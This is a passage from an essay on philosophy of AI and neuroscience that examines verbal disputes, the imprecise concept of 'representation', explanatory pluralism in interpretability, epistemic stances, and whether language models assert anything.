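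Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. His test is to ban the expression and see what they still disagree about. James's group would have nothing left to dispute. People who agree on the meaning of "planet" will agree about whether Pluto is one, but agreeing on the meaning of "killed" won't settle whether Oswald killed Kennedy. Sometimes the ban uncovers a real dispute. Two philosophers who can't say "free will" may find that they disagree about whether people are morally responsible for actions that earlier events made inevitable.

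Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode could try this with "understand". They know how LOOK-UP and EQUATION work, so they would presumably agree that a table of observations made on Earth is useless on the Moon, while the equation needs only a new value for gravity. If they also agree about which system to use for each job, their remaining disagreement seems to be mostly about the word.

Verbal disputes can still matter. Chalmers points out that people's lives may depend on what counts as murder, and that calling something "torture" changes how a community treats it. If a hospital required anyone answering patients to understand their questions, someone would have to decide whether a chatbot qualifies, even if everyone agreed about what it can do.

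### What neuroscientists mean by "representation"

The ban works best when people know what they mean by the word. Many scientists may not know what they mean by "representation", according to a survey in Favela and Machery's *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023). They emailed more than 14,000 invitations, and 736 people completed the survey. The analysis covered neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers.

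Participants read short descriptions of experiments on the fusiform face area, a part of the brain known for responding to faces. They then rated, from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree), whether its activity represented what the person was looking at. They also rated whether the activity carried information about it, was about it, responded to it, processed it or identified it. Favela and Machery varied the descriptions to find out which details mattered:

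| Detail | Effect on the use of "represents" |
|---|---|
| The recording came from one neuron or from the whole area | Very little |
| The area responded only to faces, or also to houses | Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" if it responded only to faces, with no significant effect for neuroscientists |
| The activity merely went along with seeing faces, or the area also belonged to a wider network | None found |
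| The area usually responded to faces but once responded to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to say that it misrepresented the house |

In the first three studies, participants mostly accepted "responds to", "processes" and "carries information about". For "represents", the average answer was close to "neither agree nor disagree", and the answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting into two confident camps. Yet an overwhelming majority of the same people said that cognition involves representations.

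Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation is imprecise. Scientists could reform it by specifying what a state must do to count as a representation, or drop it and describe the brain in causal and informational terms. An earlier version of the paper was titled *The Untenable Status Quo* (2022), but the published version doesn't choose between reform and elimination. In their *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation"* (2024), they doubt that either would succeed, because scientists pay little attention to philosophers' definitions and the word is too widespread to remove. They add that scientists could also live with the imprecision, as biologists do with "gene", since a loose word can be useful across disciplines.

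The survey is better evidence of uncertainty than of confusion. Participants may have avoided "misrepresents" because they wanted to know more before attributing a mistake to a brain, and Machery accepts that the data can't rule this out. The version with a wider network showed only that the area was connected to others. Someone who thinks a representation must be used might want to see what happens when the activity changes, and interventions on neural networks provide that evidence. The survey excluded computer scientists, so it doesn't show how AI researchers use the word.

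Richmond (2023), in a commentary on the survey, calls the negative verdict premature because scientific concepts do more than sort things into categories. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, argue that the word "representation" has to stay imprecise until scientists know what counts as a good explanation of perception or memory. For example, cells in the retina respond to pressure on a closed eye as well as to light. Scientists say that these cells represent light, not pressure, because the response to light is the one that matters for vision, which a definition of "representation" wouldn't have told them.

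Even when a word is unclear, temporarily banning it is useful because it forces people to be specific. Instead of "the network represents the board", a researcher can write that a probe reads the discs from the activations in a certain layer and that changing those activations changes the predicted moves. A critic who accepts this but rejects the original sentence has to say what is missing. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) pursue a similar goal without a ban in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, where they propose a core set of dimensions for describing representations.

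### Different aims

People who agree on the facts and on what the words mean may still want different explanations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) criticises the assumption that a network has one true decomposition into parts. Depending on its settings, a sparse autoencoder may find a few broad features or many narrow ones. Suppose one autoencoder finds a single feature for legal language, and a larger one finds separate features for contracts, statutes and court rulings. Anyone looking for the true features will think at least one autoencoder has failed.

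Williams and colleagues compare this with biology, where scientists can treat the firing of a neuron as a basic step or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is the real one. In the legal example, the broad feature may be enough for someone who wants the model to sound less like a lawyer, but someone who wants to know why it misquotes statutes needs the narrow ones. This view, called *explanatory pluralism*, holds that understanding a system often takes several models suited to different aims.

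Even under this kind of pluralism, explanations that contradict each other can't both be right. If one predicts that removing the legal feature leaves quotations from statutes intact and the other predicts that it ruins them, at least one is wrong, even if they were meant to explain different things. Different aims also don't account for every difference between decompositions. Two autoencoders with the same settings can find different features because they started from different random weights.

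Some of the disagreement over world models also comes from different aims. *Metaphysical Concepts in AI Should Be Judged by Their Consequences*, a 2026 position paper for ICML, recommends using such disagreements to generate experiments, by separating the meanings of a question and devising a research programme for each. "World" might mean the physical world, a game or a subject such as geography. "Model" might mean rules for how things change, or a state that a probe can read. One combination raises the question of whether a language model can predict the results of physical experiments that its training data never described. The paper judges a concept by the research it makes possible, not by whether it captures the true nature of a world model.

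### Different standards of evidence

Some disagreements persist because people have different policies about when to believe something. In a 2002 book, van Fraassen described empiricism as a *stance*, meaning a set of attitudes and policies for forming beliefs rather than a belief about the world. The philosopher Anjan Chakravartty applies the idea to disputes about what science shows to exist. *The Nature and Provenance of Epistemic Stances* (2021) quotes his call for a "permissive" conception of rationality, on which people with the same evidence can rationally adopt different stances and so hold different beliefs.

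One way to understand the difference is that realists tolerate more risk of error, while anti-realists choose to minimise it. *Meta-Stance Choice in the Scientific Realism Debate* (Pils, 2025) traces this idea to the philosopher Alison Wylie.

Suppose that 80 of 100 well-tested claims about unobservable things are true. Someone who believes them all gains 80 true beliefs and 20 false ones, while someone who suspends judgement gains neither. If a false belief is x times as bad as a true one is good, believing them all is worth

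80 − 20x,

which is positive only if x is less than 4. A realist who sets x at 1 should believe the claims, and an empiricist who sets it at 10 should not, although they agree on the figures. If they disagree about the 80 itself, they are arguing about evidence, and Laudan's list of failed theories becomes relevant again.

The same difference can arise over features in a language model. One researcher may believe the features are real parts of the model, while another uses them only for prediction and control. But researchers can't choose all their standards freely. In *A puzzle about voluntarism about rational epistemic stances*, Chakravartty argues that scientific work favours a high degree of consensus on stances. A laboratory would make little progress if half its members refused to count any intervention as evidence.

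### Do language models assert anything?

When a chatbot answers that the capital of France is Paris, has it said something? Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, points out that people use such answers to plan trips and draw conclusions, for example that Paris is in France. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that the chatbot's words are meaningless.

Experiments could settle part of this. Leighton distinguishes *norm-sensitivity*, which is adjusting to the rules of conversation, from *norm-responsibility*, which is recognising claims as one's own commitments and answering for them. He thinks current models have only norm-sensitivity. If a user tells a model that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, the model apologises and corrects itself, but it may make the same mistake in the next conversation. A responsible speaker would recognise the earlier claim as its own and defend, revise or withdraw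 it.

Researchers could test this by giving a model with long-term memory a mixture of its own earlier statements and another model's, correctly labelled and equally well supported. If it worked harder to resolve contradictions with its own statements than with the other model's, that would count against Leighton's view that models treat their earlier text as just more context. He might not accept the result, though. He says his analysis concerns current systems, but also that better training won't close the gap because the distinction is conceptual.

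Banning "say", "speak" and "assert" removes another part of the dispute. Everyone can accept that readers act on the model's sentences and that it changes its answers when they correct it. Leighton also agrees with followers of the philosopher Paul Grice that models lack the intention Grice thought a speaker needs in order to mean something. A speaker with this intention wants her audience to believe something partly because they recognise that she wants them to. Leighton and a Gricean can therefore agree about the model and differ only over whether to reserve "speak" for those who have such intentions. Leighton thinks that would be too strict, because he believes a two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" is using language without any such intention.

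But one disagreement remains even with the ban. Suppose a model writes that a train leaves at three, and it leaves at four. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can't call the sentence false, because they consider it meaningless, and a meaningless string is neither true nor false. On Leighton's account, the sentence is about the train if people are entitled to treat it that way. They are entitled if anyone may challenge the sentence, if the timetable counts as evidence against it, and if they have to stop relying on it once it turns out to be wrong. By that standard, the sentence is false. Both sides expect the same things to happen at the station, so their disagreement is about what meaning depends on.

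Leighton advises starting from what the rival theories share, which is that language helps people coordinate, and adding intentions, causal links or biological functions only when a particular purpose requires them. He calls this *irenic pragmatism* ("irenic" means peace-making). He thinks nothing needs to be added to explain how a chatbot helps someone catch a train. Detecting lies requires more. Williams and colleagues explain that people usually define lying as asserting something one doesn't believe, so a researcher who hopes to find lies in a model's activations has to look for something like beliefs.

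There is less agreement than Leighton suggests. He says most parties agree that language models lack mental states, but Williams and colleagues call it highly controversial whether the most advanced models have beliefs and intentions. Some of that controversy, like the dispute over Searle's room, is about what conclusions evidence could ever justify.

One careful person can say that language models speak, meaning that they take part in conversations and respond to correction, while another can deny it, meaning that the models don't take responsibility for what they write. Whether the models' sentences are true or false in their own right remains open.

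### Does the question have a true answer?

A realist about meaning may find this evasive, because the sentence about the train is either false or not, and listing the purposes each answer serves doesn't settle which. The objection is strongest against judging concepts only by the research they lead to. The concept of the aether led to decades of research, but the aether doesn't exist. Similarly, whether a model can suffer doesn't depend on whether the concept of consciousness has ever led to a good experiment.

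Pluralists can reply that two interpretations may stand without both being true. Two doctors may reasonably reach different diagnoses from the same symptoms, although the patient has only one disease. The descriptions in terms of neurons and ion channels, by contrast, can both be true. The questions about words and aims are meant to tell such cases apart, and they needn't dissolve every dispute. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, counts more philosophical disputes as substantive than Carnap did.

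Another objection is that theories of content can compete like other theories, and we should prefer the one that explains most. Suppose we could predict how a model would handle unfamiliar texts if we treated the latitude direction as being about places, but not if we treated it as being about words. That would be a good reason to prefer a theory on which the direction is about places. A pluralist should accept this, because an experiment would have distinguished between the competing theories.

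But the winning interpretation also has to beat explanations that don't mention content. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, report an argument by John Krakauer and William Ramsey that purely causal explanations of the brain can bring the same benefits as explanations in terms of representations. If so, once we know that a state carries a certain number and drives the output, adding that the state is about Oslo may not help us predict anything more. A theory might also be best at explaining a model's behaviour without being best at explaining how training produced it, so more than one theory could win on explanatory power.

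### Whose purposes count

If we choose between interpretations by their usefulness, we have to specify whom they should be useful to. A company might benefit from advertising that its chatbot "knows" the answer, then telling a court that it "only predicts text" when the answer turns out to be wrong. Its customers would be better off with one consistent description. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) holds that usefulness in a particular context justifies a belief, but predicts that people will regard some AI systems as persons even where this is probably harmful. An interpretation's popularity is therefore poor evidence that it is useful.

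A pragmatist can reply that people who defend a concept by its usefulness should say what it is for and who is harmed if it misleads, so that others can check whether it serves that purpose. This makes it harder for the company to get away with its two descriptions, but it doesn't determine whether the company's purposes or the customers' should come first. That is a moral and political question, and pragmatism about concepts has to get the answer from elsewhere.

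### Indefensible interpretations

Some interpretations are still unacceptable. The intervention results contradict the claim that the Othello network picks its moves without using any information about the board, whatever the interpreter's purpose or stance.

Other interpretations fail because a word changes meaning partway through the argument. For example, a probe may show that a model's internal state carries information about latitude. That is enough to call the state a representation in the weakest sense, but it doesn't show that the state can misrepresent latitude, still less that the model understands geography. An interpretation also fails if it applies a standard to only one side, such as by counting failures on easy questions against models but not against people.

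A stance can also fail by the standards of the person who holds it. According to *Revisiting stance voluntarism*, van Fraassen counts a stance as rational only if it doesn't lead to "self-sabotage" by those standards. A pragmatist fails in this way if she can't name anything that her favourite concept helps people do. A researcher also fails in this way if he presents "this model has a world model" as an empirical finding but redefines "world model" after every unfavourable result. His experiments then give no reason to believe the claim, even if it is true.
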